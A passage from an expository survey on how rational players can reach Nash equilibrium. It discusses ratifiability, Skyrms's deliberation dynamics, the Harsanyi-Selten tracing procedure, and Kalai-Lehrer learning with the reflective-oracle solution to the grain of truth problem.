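Agents who share a reflective oracle meet these conditions, but only some of them because of the oracle.

| Condition | What supplies it |
|---|---|
| Players know the payoffs | The world program and the payoff tables in the agents' programs |
| Players know that the others are rational | The text of the others' programs, together with the oracle's reflectiveness |
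| Players know the others' conjectures | The oracle, which answers queries about any agent's program |
| Common prior | The single table of probabilities behind everyone's answers |
| Independent beliefs about different opponents | The independence of separate calls to the oracle |

The last row fails for the correlated oracles of the previous section, which is why they could take three players outside every Nash equilibrium.

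In another respect, the theorem about oracles resembles Aumann and Brandenburger's opening observation more than their main results. The observation also holds for players who actually randomise and know one another's mixtures, as the agents in Theorem 4.1 do. These agents need no knowledge about one another's knowledge, because each maximises against the actual probabilities of the others' actions. Aumann and Brandenburger assume that players know the mixtures, and an oracle could give them that knowledge even though each mixture depends on the others.

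### Does rationality dictate beliefs about other people?

Aumann and Brandenburger describe what players do and believe, and deliberately leave aside why they believe it. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey had already argued, in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), that rationality alone could not explain why players hold their beliefs. Levi (1998) summarises their case in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*. A rational player maximises expected payoff given her probabilities for the others' moves, but no principle of Bayesian rationality determines what those probabilities should be. Whether her opponents are rational, and whether they think she is, are questions of fact that she should answer from whatever evidence she has. Players who do all this correctly need not reach a Nash equilibrium or any other "solution" of the game.

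The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn took a similar view the same year in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* (1982). He observes that we usually treat other people as we treat traffic or the weather, as more or less predictable parts of the world. Game theory begins when we try to predict them by working out their aims and beliefs, which makes it a special case of decision theory. Spohn also finds a gap in the argument, which goes back to Nash's thesis, that a rational solution known to everybody has to be an equilibrium. The argument shows that if a theory singles out one choice for each player, those choices must form an equilibrium, but not that rationality singles out any choice at all.

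Harsanyi answered Kadane and Larkey in a comment in the same journal. Players often know that the others are rational and expect rationality in return. Harsanyi argued that rejecting the solutions of game theory throws this information away. Kadane and Larkey could reply that a good Bayesian uses all her information, including this. Bernheim's and Pearce's results show fairly exactly how much she can infer from it. It settles the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't exclude any action in the stag hunt or Matching Pennies.

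A different argument for equilibrium applies to games like Matching Pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who tosses a fair coin has an expected payoff of 0.5 whatever the opponent does, and no other strategy guarantees as much. Spohn objects that this argument relies on a new decision rule, maximising the worst-case expected payoff, which nobody would accept for decisions in general. A player who thinks the opponent will choose heads with probability 0.6 can expect 0.6 from the best reply, and so needs a reason to accept the guaranteed 0.5 instead.

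*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests a better reply to Kadane and Larkey. Two players who have just met often have the same evidence about the game. If rationality determines what anyone should conclude from given evidence, each can work out what the other will conclude. The textbook gives this as one reason to think that players can replicate each other's deliberation. The assumption about rationality is a strong one, since many Bayesians hold that people with the same evidence may reasonably start from different probabilities. Even if we grant it, we still need to know how the players deliberate.

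### Thinking a few steps ahead

People who try to outguess each other often start with a guess and reason a few steps from there. In Matching Pennies, suppose the starting guess is that player 1 will show heads. Player 2's best reply is tails, and player 1's best reply to that is tails. Player 2's best reply to that is heads, and player 1's best reply to that is heads, so after four steps they are back at the starting guess.

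The winner depends on where each player stops reasoning. If player 2 stops after the first step and player 1 after the second, both show tails and player 1 wins. If player 2 had gone on to the third step, she would have shown heads and won. The winner is always the player who is one step ahead, so no depth of reasoning lets both players predict each other correctly.

In the stag hunt, the same method settles at once. If the starting guess gives stag a probability above one half, the best reply is stag, and the best reply to stag is also stag, so both players hunt stag however many steps they reason. If the guess is below one half, both hunt hare. The outcome therefore depends only on the starting guess. Bernheim found that several plausible kinds of limited reasoning lead to choices that are at least nearly rationalizable, but in these two games every choice is rationalizable anyway.

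### Decisions that stay good once made

A player who follows the reasoning in Matching Pennies keeps changing her mind because each decision gives her a reason to reverse it. Richard Jeffrey made stability against such reversals a condition of rational choice in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). An action is ratifiable if it still looks best when the agent assumes she has decided on it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, formalizes this condition using U(B | A), the causal expected payoff of action B, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have on learning that she will do A. Action A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B.

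Jeffrey wanted to bring evidential decision theory into line with causal decision theory in cases like the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. A prisoner who learns that she will stay silent can infer that the copy will too. But confessing would still be better for her, as it is whatever the copy decides, so only confessing is ratifiable.

In *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, Harper (1986) applies the condition to a problem called Death in Damascus. A traveller can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death, who is very good at predicting such choices, will wait in one of them, and the traveller survives only if he is in the other. If he decides to stay, he has evidence that Death will be in Damascus, so he would do better to go. Likewise, if he decides to go, he would do better to stay. This is Matching Pennies with Death as the player who wants to match, and neither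 of the traveller's actions is ratifiable.

Harper therefore lets the traveller choose a mixed strategy. If he stays in Damascus with a probability above one half, he should expect Death there and would do better to go to Aleppo for certain. If the probability is below one half, he would do better to stay. At exactly one half, Death has no reason to prefer either city, and if the traveller thinks Death is equally likely to choose either, he cannot do better by changing his strategy. Tossing a fair coin is the only ratifiable choice, just as it is the only equilibrium strategy in Matching Pennies.

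This depends on Harper's explicit assumption that Death can predict which mixed strategy the traveller chooses, but not how the coin will land. Reflective oracles involve the same assumption, because separate calls to them must be independent. Skyrms points out that we can't take it for granted, since a predictor might foresee the result of the coin toss, or tossing a coin might itself make the traveller worse off. In such cases there may be no ratifiable choice. Harper regards them as pathological and is content for causal decision theory to recommend nothing. Skyrms thinks that someone who recognises the situation may as well take whatever currently looks best and expect to regret it.

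Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, questions the mixed decision itself, arguing that a defence of it by Frank Arntzenius and David Wallace relies on miscalculating expected utilities in many of these cases.

Reed Richter also objected that seeking stability can lead an agent into danger. Suppose you and a partner each choose between two actions, and you expect your partner to do exactly what you do. If you both take the first, you each get 10. If you choose differently, you each get 100, and if you both take the second, you each lose 1,000. Richter thought you should obviously take the first, which isn't ratifiable. Harper replied that the stable choice is to take the first action with a probability of about 0.924. If your partner independently mixes in the same way, you each expect 16.8, which is more than the safe 10.

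In the stag hunt against an accurate predictor who also wants the stag, ratifiability excludes neither action. If you learn that you will hunt stag, you expect the predictor to do the same, and if you learn that you will hunt hare, you expect the predictor not to hunt stag. Either way, you have no reason to switch. Harper's rule is then to choose the ratifiable action with the highest causal expected payoff, so the choice depends on how likely you thought it was, before deciding, that the predictor would hunt stag.

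Ellery Eells, Harper and Hyun Song Shin applied ratifiability to games, and James Joyce and Allan Gibbard later discussed its place in causal decision theory. Skyrms explains the connection, building on an argument of Aumann's. If every player knows that she will maximise expected payoff once she has her private information, and knows how she would break any tie, she can be sure that she will do something ratifiable. If all the players also have the same probabilities, they are at a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody has a reason to disobey a mediator's private recommendations. If they also already know what they are going to do, they are at a Nash equilibrium. As in Aumann and Brandenburger's work, reaching Nash equilibrium requires additional knowledge rather than greater rationality.

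### Skyrms's model of deliberation

Ratifiability tests a decision but doesn't say how to reach one. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, a book also published in 1990, Skyrms describes a process that could. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, sets out its rules. At each stage a player has a state of indecision, which is a probability for each of her possible actions. If she had to act immediately, she would act with these probabilities, and the expected payoff of doing so is her status quo. The covetability of an action, cov(A), is the amount by which its expected payoff exceeds the status quo, or 0 if it doesn't. She then changes the probability of each action from p(A) to

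p′(A) = (k × p(A) + cov(A)) / (k + the sum of all the covetabilities).

The number k is her index of caution, and a higher k means smaller steps. When k is 1, this is the function Nash used in his 1951 proof that equilibria exist. Skyrms uses it to model someone making up her mind.

She doesn't just take the action that looks best now, because her deliberation may produce new information. She knows that the other players are deliberating in the same way, so after each step she works through their calculations, finds their new states of indecision and adopts these as her probabilities for what they will do. Skyrms calls this updating by emulation. It avoids the endless simulation that made the programs described earlier fail, because at each step she reproduces one finite calculation, using numbers that everybody already has.

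A player is at a deliberational equilibrium when another step of deliberation would change nothing. If her rule "seeks the good", it raises the probability of an action only if the action beats her status quo, and it raises the total probability of all the actions that do. At equilibrium, therefore, no action beats the status quo, so her state of indecision, treated as a mixed strategy, is a best response to the others' states. Skyrms's theorem follows from this. If the players start from a common prior, update by emulation and use rules that seek the good, and all of this is common knowledge, then every player is at a deliberational equilibrium exactly when their states of indecision form a Nash equilibrium.

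In the stag hunt, suppose both hunters start with a probability of 0.6 for stag, and k is 1. Stag is worth 0.6 and hare 0.5, so the status quo is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56. Stag has a covetability of 0.04 and hare has a covetability of 0, so the new probability of stag is (0.6 + 0.04)/1.04, or about 0.615. If the hunters start at 0.4 instead, the status quo is worth 0.46, hare has a covetability of 0.04, and the probability of stag falls to 0.4/1.04, or about 0.385.

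| Steps taken | Starting at 0.6 | Starting at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.385 |
| 2 | 0.632 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 0.649 | 0.351 |
| 10 | 0.765 | 0.235 |
| 20 | 0.865 | 0.135 |

The first pair moves towards 1 and the second towards 0. Two hunters who start at exactly one half stay there. The starting point therefore selects the equilibrium, which the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't do.

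The hunters don't need to start with the same inclination. Suppose hunter 1 starts at 0.8 and hunter 2 at 0.3, and both know both numbers. Hunter 1 shifts towards hare, because his companion seems unlikely to join him, while hunter 2 shifts towards stag. After one step they are at about 0.69 and 0.42, and after three at about 0.65 and 0.52. Both are then above one half, and both move towards stag. But if hunter 2 is more cautious and has a k of 10, her inclination barely changes while hunter 1's falls. After five steps they are at about 0.46 and 0.33, and both end up hunting hare. So when their starting points differ, the hunters must also know each other's rules of deliberation to emulate each other correctly.

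Skyrms's theorem identifies where deliberation can stop, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In Death in Damascus, suppose a traveller treats his own probability of staying as the probability that Death will be in Damascus. If he starts at 0.6, he moves to 0.536, 0.516 and 0.508, and settles at one half. Two deliberators who play Matching Pennies against each other can fail to settle. If player 1 starts with a probability of 0.6 for heads and player 2 with 0.5, and k is 1, then after seven steps they are at about 0.38 and 0.52. They have gone halfway round the equilibrium and are slightly further from it than when they started. A larger k makes the circle smaller, but they never reach the fair coin unless they land on it exactly. The oracle's probabilities avoid this problem because they satisfy all the conditions at once and nobody has to reach them by deliberating.

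Deliberation can also discard some equilibria. In the forest with no hares, both hunting hare was an equilibrium until a little noise removed it. Pacuit uses a game with the same structure to show that deliberation also removes this equilibrium if the players start with some probability on every action. Each hunter then expects slightly more than nothing from hunting stag, so both move towards it.

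The result now depends on where the players start, and Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, shows that a natural starting point can lead them to the wrong outcome. Player 1 can take a safe payoff of 0.6 or choose left or right. If he gives up the safe payoff, player 2 knows he did and tries to guess whether he went left or right. Left gives him 1 if she guesses left and 0 if she guesses right. Right gives him 0.8 if she guesses left and 0.2 if she guesses right. Going right makes no sense for him, because if player 2 expected it, she would guess right and leave him with 0.2. So if he gives up the safe payoff, she should conclude that he went left, and he should go left and get 1.

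Skyrmsian deliberators who start with equal probabilities for all their actions never work this out. Left and right are each worth 0.5 to player 1, so he moves away from both at the same rate. Player 2 then has no reason to favour either guess and ends up taking the safe 0.6. The result is a Nash equilibrium, but Harper argues that rational players would not choose it. To exclude the starting point that leads there, we would have to reason about what rational players would do in this game, which deliberation was supposed to make unnecessary.

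The common-knowledge assumptions are also demanding, because before deliberating, each player has to know exactly how inclined the others are towards each action. The outcome can also depend on who interacts with whom. *Local interactions and the dynamics of rational deliberation* extends the model to players who interact only locally, and finds that their deliberation can settle on states that match no Nash equilibrium of the underlying game.

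### The tracing procedure

Harsanyi and Selten proposed another way to get from prior beliefs to a single equilibrium, the tracing procedure. It starts from a prior, a shared set of probabilities for what each player will do, and defines a game for each number *t* from 0 to 1. In game *t*, a player's payoff is 1 − *t* times what she would get if the others acted according to the prior, plus *t* times what she gets from their actual strategies. At *t* = 0 each player makes a best response to the prior, and at *t* = 1 the game is the original one. The procedure follows a continuous path of equilibria from the first game to the last and takes the equilibrium at the end as the solution.

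When the hunters' starting probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, hunter 1 expects little help at *t* = 0 and hunts hare, while hunter 2 expects plenty and hunts stag. As *t* rises, each gives more weight to what the other is actually doing. Stag is worth 0.3(1 − *t*) + *t* to hunter 1, which reaches 0.5 when *t* is about 0.29. It is worth 0.8(1 − *t*) to hunter 2, which would not fall to 0.5 until *t* was 0.375. Hunter 1 therefore switches first, and both hunt stag from then on. Deliberators with equal caution reached the same result, but caution plays no part here. Both hunt stag throughout if they both start at 0.6, and hare throughout if they both start at 0.4.

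The procedure also does better in Matching Pennies. If the prior gives each player a 0.6 probability of playing heads, the path ends with both playing heads with probability 0.5, whereas Skyrms's deliberators would keep circling. The procedure succeeds because every point on the path is an equilibrium, so the players never have to adjust to each other's last step. But this also makes it weaker as an account of reasoning. Since the players are already in an equilibrium of game *t* at each value of *t*, the procedure explains how one equilibrium leads to another but assumes that players can find the equilibria on the path.

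It also needs a prior. Harsanyi and Selten proposed a way to calculate one from the payoffs, and if all the players used it, they would reach the same equilibrium. But this raises Kadane and Larkey's question again, because a player should adopt this prior only if she has reason to think the others do.

### Can a deliberator predict herself?

Ratifiability and Skyrms's model both give a player probabilities for her own actions while she is still deciding among them. Isaac Levi doubted that this makes sense. Suppose a player is certain that she will choose rationally and has worked out which of her options are rational. She must then give her irrational options probability 0. In Levi's view, something she is certain she won't do is no longer an option for her, so her probabilities would have settled the matter before she chose. Betting odds can't measure these probabilities either. If someone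 offers her a bet on whether she will hunt stag, she can win it by hunting stag, so the odds she accepts reveal what she wants to do and not how likely she thinks it is.

One reply is that a deliberator isn't yet certain what she will conclude. She may know she will choose rationally without knowing which choice is rational, much as someone halfway through a long sum knows she will get the right answer but not what it is. This fits Skyrms's model, in which a player who is still deliberating has calculations left to finish.

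For games, a further reply concedes most of Levi's point. Nobody denies that other players may assign probabilities to a player's actions, and in Aumann and Brandenburger's theorems a mixed strategy represents only those probabilities. We can read Skyrms's states of indecision in the same way. When hunter 1 moves from 0.6 to 0.615, the new number is what hunter 2 will believe about him after she has emulated his calculation, and he needs it only to predict what she will do next. Agents who consult a reflective oracle avoid the problem in a similar way, because the probabilities of their own actions appear only in the oracle's table.

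## Can players learn each other's strategies and reach equilibrium?

Players who repeat the same game can check their beliefs about each other against experience, unlike players who meet only once. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players who learn this way end up close to a Nash equilibrium, provided that each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years to find a rich class of strategies that satisfies it, and the solution uses reflective oracles.

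### Why a grain of truth is enough

Kalai and Lehrer consider a game that the same players repeat forever, seeing all of each other's past actions. Each player starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies the others might be using, and updates it by Bayes' rule. After each round, she multiplies each strategy's probability by the probability that the strategy gave to the action she just saw, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

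The theorem requires each player to know her own payoffs and to maximise her expected payoff under her beliefs, giving less weight to later rounds. She doesn't need to know the other players' payoffs or assume that they are rational. Her prior must contain a grain of truth, which in the simplest case means that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others are using. *Belief Learning*, a survey article, notes that it is enough for her to give positive probability to every set of histories that has positive probability under the actual strategies, which is a weaker condition. For any ε above 0, the players then almost certainly reach a round after which their play is close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only her own.

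To see why such a small prior probability is enough, suppose that hunter 1 gives probability 0.01 to the strategy hunter 2 is using, and that her strategy never randomises. Each day, after she acts, Bayes' rule divides his probability for her true strategy by the probability he had given to her action. If he had given that action less than one half, his probability for the true strategy more than doubles. Starting from 0.01, it can double only six times without exceeding 1, so he can give her action less than one half at most six times in the whole infinite game. With a prior probability of 0.0001, the limit would be thirteen.

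If hunter 2 randomises, a similar limit holds on average. We can measure the error of a forecast by the expected logarithm of the true probability divided by the forecast probability. The expected total of these errors over the whole game is at most the logarithm of 1/0.01, or about 4.6. If he gives an action probability 0.9 when she is tossing a fair coin, the error is about 0.51, so on average he makes at most about nine forecasts that bad.

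Once the forecasts are accurate, each player is maximising her expected payoff using beliefs that are nearly true, so her strategy is nearly a best response to what the others are doing. Before then, she may have no reason to play an equilibrium strategy. Wyeth and colleagues point out that in rock-paper-scissors, a Bayesian whose opponent has usually chosen rock might well choose paper instead of randomising.

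### Grim triggers in the prisoner's dilemma

Wyeth and colleagues work through Kalai and Lehrer's example, an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the rescaled payoffs used earlier, a prisoner gets 1 for confessing alone, 0.875 if both stay silent, 0.375 if both confess and 0 for staying silent alone.

Let g₁₀ be the strategy of staying silent for nine rounds and confessing from the tenth round on. If the other prisoner confesses before then, a prisoner using g₁₀ confesses in every later round. There is a similar strategy for each round number, and also g∞, which never confesses first. Game theorists call these grim-trigger strategies because a single confession sets off confessions for ever.

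Suppose that each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and that prisoner 1 thinks prisoner 2 is using either g₁₀ or g∞. He can confess in round 9, just before g₁₀ would. He then gets 1 in that round and 0.375 in every later round, which is worth 4.375 in total, valued from round 9. If he instead stays silent for as long as she does, his total from round 9 is 8.75 if she is using g∞, but only about 3.91 if she is using g₁₀, because she will confess in round 10 while he stays silent. Staying silent is better if he gives g∞ a probability above about 0.096.

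His best response is a grim-trigger strategy either way, because confessing in round 9 is g₉ and staying silent for as long as she does is g∞. The same is true for any other prior over these strategies. After the first confession, every strategy on the list confesses for ever, and the best response is to confess for ever too. If both prisoners give positive probability to all of these strategies, each prior contains a grain of truth. They end up either silent for ever or, from some round on, confessing for ever.

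This depends on a carefully chosen list. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* points out that adding tit-for-tat, which stays silent at first and then copies the other player's last action, breaks the property. Suppose prisoner 1 has confessed first and now thinks prisoner 2 may be playing tit-for-tat. He can stay silent for one round while she confesses, which lowers his payoff by 0.375, and perhaps restore the silence, which raises it by 0.5 in every later round. If he is patient and thinks tit-for-tat is likely enough, this is his best plan. But a grim-trigger strategy never returns to silence, and tit-for-tat does not return to it while the other player is still confessing, so his best response is not on the list.

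### The best response missing from the list

The same thing happens in the stag hunt. Suppose two hunters go out every day, and each thinks that the other either always hunts stag or always hunts hare. Hunter 1 gives "always stag" a probability of 0.8, and hunter 2 gives it 0.3. On the first day, hunter 1 hunts stag and hunter 2 hunts hare. Each is now certain that the other will do the same again, so on the second day hunter 1 hunts hare and hunter 2 hunts stag. Both have now seen something they gave probability 0, so they can't use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs.

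Each hunter's actual strategy was to act on the prior on the first day, then copy the other's first-day action from the second day on. We could add strategies of this kind to both lists, but that changes the best responses. Suppose hunter 1 now believes that hunter 2 plays "hare on the first day, then copy" with probability 0.6 and "always hare" with probability 0.4. Hunting stag on the first day is sure to fail, but it may lead her to hunt stag from then on. He loses 0.5 on the first day and gains an average of 0.1 on the second day and 0.3 on each later day, when he knows which strategy she is using. If he is patient, his best response is to hunt stag for two days and then copy what she did on the second day, a strategy that isn't on the longer list either. If we add it, hunter 2 has a new reason to hunt stag on the second day, which can change her best response.

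The grain of truth problem is to find a class of strategies that is large enough to be interesting and still contains the best responses of players who believe that the others' strategies come from it. When the Future of Humanity Institute (2016), a research centre at Oxford, announced the solution, it said that each time we add the best strategy to the class, the new best strategy is usually another one outside it.

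Classes that are too small or too large are easy to find. If each player's class contains only her strategy in some Nash equilibrium, the condition holds, but nobody learns anything. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but no prior can cover it. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996) gives a short proof. For any rule that forecasts whether an opponent will go left or right, there is a strategy that goes left whenever the rule gives left a probability of at most one half, and right otherwise. Against this strategy, the forecast is wrong by at least one half in every round.

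Several natural classes between these extremes also fail. In fictitious play, one of the oldest models of learning, each player in effect believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. In Matching Pennies, her best response is almost always to show one particular face, which changes as her estimate does, so she does not play with a fixed probability herself. (The overall frequencies of heads and tails still approach one half, but *Belief Learning* notes that play may follow an obvious cycle.) Players who believe that their opponents remember only the last *k* rounds need a longer memory themselves to respond optimally. Ordinary computer programs have a similar problem, because a Bayesian usually needs more computing power than the environment she is trying to predict.

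### A class that contains its own best responses

Wyeth and colleagues fix a reflective oracle and consider the class of all strategies that a program can carry out by calling it, including every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out. We can list these programs in order. Some may never halt, but the oracle divides their missing probability among the available actions, so every program on the list yields a proper strategy.

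A player also needs a prior over this class. A player who is unsure which strategy her opponent is using makes the same forecasts as one who is certain that he is using a suitable mixture of those strategies. For example, giving equal probability to "always stag" and "always hare" leads to the same forecasts as believing that he tosses a coin on the first day to choose between stag and hare, then repeats that choice forever. We can therefore write a prior as a single strategy.

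Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy, ζ (zeta), that belongs to the class and also dominates it. For every strategy π in the class, there is a positive number *c* such that ζ gives every history at least *c* times the probability that π gives it. (In game theory, "dominant" usually describes a strategy that is best whatever the others do, but here it does not refer to payoffs.) The same property limited the hunter's forecasting errors, with the prior probability of 0.01 as *c*. A player who believes that her opponent is playing ζ will therefore learn to predict any strategy in the class.

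If the weights of the strategies add up to 1, ζ can be the weighted average of the strategies. But theories of prediction often give larger weights to shorter programs, and these weights may add up to less than 1, with a total that a program can only approximate from below. This causes trouble because the probability of the next action is the probability of the history including that action divided by the probability of the history so far. If we can only approximate both from below, we cannot tell whether an estimate of their ratio is too high or too low.

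Wyeth and colleagues get round this with a program Q that has access to its own text. For the denominator, Q uses the probability that Q itself, as completed by the oracle, gives to the history so far. It can find this number to any accuracy by querying the oracle about its own behaviour on shorter histories, so it never has to run itself. For the numerator, it uses the weighted sum over all strategies in the class, approximated from below. The strategy ζ is Q's behaviour after the oracle has completed it. Completion can only raise probabilities, so

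ζ(next action, given the history) ≥ [sum of *w*(π) × π(history and next action)] / ζ(history),

where *w*(π) is the weight of strategy π. Multiplying both sides by ζ(history) gives

ζ(history and next action) ≥ sum of *w*(π) × π(history and next action).

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so ζ dominates every π in the class, with *c* equal to *w*(π).

It remains to show that the best response is also in the class. If a player knows the game and believes that each opponent is playing ζ, a program with the oracle can estimate the probabilities of her environment. The procedure described earlier for games with many moves then gives a program for her best response, which uses an oracle query to settle ties. This program needs only the same oracle, so its strategy is in the class and ζ already gives it positive weight.

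The list already includes the best response. Its program contains the text of ζ, and ζ averages over a list that includes this program. This circularity is harmless because the programs only query the oracle about each other.

Theorem 21 of the paper combines this with Kalai and Lehrer's result. Suppose the players repeat a computable game forever, and each uses ζ to represent her uncertainty about every opponent and plays a best response to these beliefs. Then for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a round after which they play approximately like an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

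In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed a class of environments that contains a mixture over itself, and proved that the optimal policies in these environments can be computed with the same oracle. They stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately applied, but Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper neither constructed the required class of strategies nor proved that it met the theorem's conditions. Players also don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, although the 2016 paper said they did. A player with prior ζ learns to predict any opponent in the class, Bayesian or not. Wyeth and colleagues also extend the oracle to more than two possible outputs, so players can have different sets of actions without encoding everything in bits.

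### What kind of equilibrium the players reach

The players approach an equilibrium of the repeated game, which need not consist of equilibria of the single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual confession is the only equilibrium of a single round, but with the payoffs above, two prisoners who both use g∞ are in an equilibrium of the repeated game if they value each round at least 0.2 times as much as the one before. In the stag hunt, even hunters who care only about the current day have many equilibria, because any sequence of one-day equilibria is an equilibrium of the repeated game. For example, they might hunt stag on weekdays and hare at weekends. Patience usually adds more equilibria, so the theorem is often of little use for predicting what the players will do.

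The players also learn only about situations that occur. If both hunters settle on hare, hunter 1 never finds out what hunter 2 would have done the day after seeing him hunt stag, and he may always be wrong about it. As *Belief Learning* explains, the course of play converges, becoming nearly the same as some set of equilibrium strategies would produce. The players' own strategies may still differ from that set in situations that never arise. By contrast, players who know each other's strategies, as in the earlier results about long games, can play optimally after every history.

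In Matching Pennies the theorem is more informative, because the only equilibrium of the repeated game is for both players to toss a fair coin in every round. Wyeth and colleagues consider very impatient players, for whom nearly all the value lies in the current round. Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability 1/2 + *a* and player 2 with probability 1/2 + *b*. Player 1 could gain |*b*| − 2*ab* by switching to a best response in this round, and player 2 could gain |*a*| + 2*ab*. In an ε-Nash equilibrium of the single round, neither gain can exceed ε, so their sum, |*a*| + |*b*|, is at most 2ε. If ε is 0.01, both probabilities must lie between 0.48 and 0.52.

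For patient players, the same ε allows larger departures from the fair coin. If the current round makes up only 1 per cent of the total value, a player could show heads for certain in that round and the opponent could gain at most 0.005 by exploiting it. Keeping patient players close to the fair coin therefore requires a smaller ε, and so perhaps a longer wait.

These players randomise even though a Bayesian who maximises expected payoff always has a best response that doesn't involve chance. In Matching Pennies, two such players cannot both predict correctly if each shows a definite face, as we saw with programs that read each other. If they care only about the current round, both can forecast accurately only when heads and tails give each of them exactly the same expected payoff, in which case the oracle may answer at random.

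### Nachbar's conflict between prediction and optimisation

Nachbar asks whether players would learn to predict each other if their priors were merely cautious, without already being in a kind of equilibrium. He supposes that each player has a set of "conventional" strategies, which she slightly prefers when they are otherwise as good as any other. He wants each player to learn to predict the other when both use conventional strategies, and he wants each to have a conventional strategy that is a best response to her beliefs.

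To avoid assuming the conclusion, the conventional sets have to be neutral. They must not depend on the payoffs, and they must treat all players and all actions alike. If a strategy is conventional, so are trivial variants, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. Giving a player more actions must not shrink her set. For every conventional strategy that randomises, the set must also contain a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the randomising one might have taken. Nachbar proved that under these conditions, no beliefs in repeated Matching Pennies satisfy both requirements for both players, however patient they are. The same holds in any game where neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, if the players are impatient enough.

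In Matching Pennies, suppose player 1 has a conventional deterministic strategy that is a best response to his beliefs. Player 2 has a strategy that always shows the opposite face to his. If his strategy is a computer program, for example, she can run it and reverse the output. Against her, he gets 0 in every round, although he could average 0.5 by flipping a fair coin. If he could learn to predict her, he would stop losing, so he must be unable to learn her strategy. But neutrality makes a strategy like hers conventional, so he ought to be able to learn it. Randomising doesn't help him, because if a randomising strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy that takes only actions it might have taken, and one of these is conventional too.

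*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) later proved a more general version for a large class of repeated games. It concerns sets of strategies that the players can learn to predict, that include certain variations on their own members, and that contain best responses to the players' beliefs. *Belief Learning* reports that the result also covers players who only come close to maximising.

The strategies in Wyeth and colleagues' class satisfy every condition except the one about deterministic counterparts. Their proof uses a strategy that works through the list of all programs. In round *t* it queries the oracle about which action program *t* is more likely to take after the history so far, and it takes the other action. If program *t* is deterministic, the oracle's answer is certain, so the strategy is certain to differ from that program. So no deterministic strategy in the class can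 always choose actions that this strategy might take. The strategy is itself on the list, and in the round that matches its own number it acts as the liar machine and has to toss a fair coin.

The argument about Matching Pennies therefore fails here. At a tie, player 1 acts on a random answer from the oracle, which player 2 cannot foresee, so she cannot always show the opposite face. A deterministic rule such as "show heads at a tie" would be just as good a response to player 1's beliefs. But a program following that rule would have to recognise exact ties, which it cannot do by estimating the two payoffs.

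Nachbar defends the condition about deterministic strategies by arguing that a randomising strategy is always more complicated than the deterministic one that ranks the actions and always takes the highest-ranked action the randomising strategy might take. That is plausible for ordinary programs, but with a reflective oracle the deterministic strategy can be the more complicated one. A program can randomise at a tie with one query, but there may be no program in the class that can do the same thing without chance.

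Nachbar's theorem does not rule out the reflective-oracle result, but the lesson he drew from it may still apply. He concluded that if players both optimise and learn to predict, a good deal of equilibration must have taken place before the game begins. The players in Theorem 21 start out ignorant of each other's strategies, but they share an oracle whose answers about all their programs are already consistent, which looks like equilibration before the first round. Wyeth and colleagues similarly concede that equilibria arise naturally to the extent that it is natural to give the players a common oracle.

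### Foster and Young's unknown payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found a different obstacle, which doesn't depend on any assumption about the players' priors or how they learn. In their example, A and B play Matching Pennies every day for small prizes. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which coin shows heads. Each player knows how much they like the prizes, but not how much the other does.

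As before, both players can predict well only if both randomise, and a strict maximiser randomises only if her two actions have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose that after ten days B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127. B is indifferent only if her tastes make her two actions equally good at exactly that probability. But her forecast depends only on her initial beliefs and the history of play, and ten days of play have only about a million possible histories, so she has at most about a million possible forecasts. If nature drew her tastes from a continuous range, the probability that they make her indifferent at any of these forecasts is zero. The same is true on every other day.

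The theorem extends this to patient players, who might use more elaborate strategies. It applies to two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss and every equilibrium uses all the actions. If each payoff is changed once, before play begins, by a small random amount from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium. The average frequencies of heads and tails may still look like an equilibrium to an outside observer, as they do in fictitious play.

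Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players' payoffs cannot be arbitrary real numbers. The class of strategies is countable because there are only countably many programs, and the prior gives each strategy positive probability. If a player's payoff were a random real number, almost certainly no program could compute it, and her strategy could fall outside the class. *Belief Learning* makes the same distinction in ordinary Bayesian models. Players who learn to predict each other in Matching Pennies approach the fair coin if their actual payoffs had positive probability in advance, but strict maximisers do not if the payoffs came from a continuous distribution.

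This answers the claim that ties have probability zero, but it doesn't explain how the players reach exact ties. Wyeth and colleagues attribute this to programs that sometimes fail to halt. The oracle determines how these programs' probabilities are completed, and ζ averages over all of them, so the oracle can influence forecasts enough to make the two actions in Matching Pennies exactly equal in value. Foster and Young assume that forecasts cannot depend on payoffs the forecaster doesn't know. But a reflective oracle's answers must be correct about every program, including the other player's, which contains her payoffs, so forecasts made with the oracle can depend on them.

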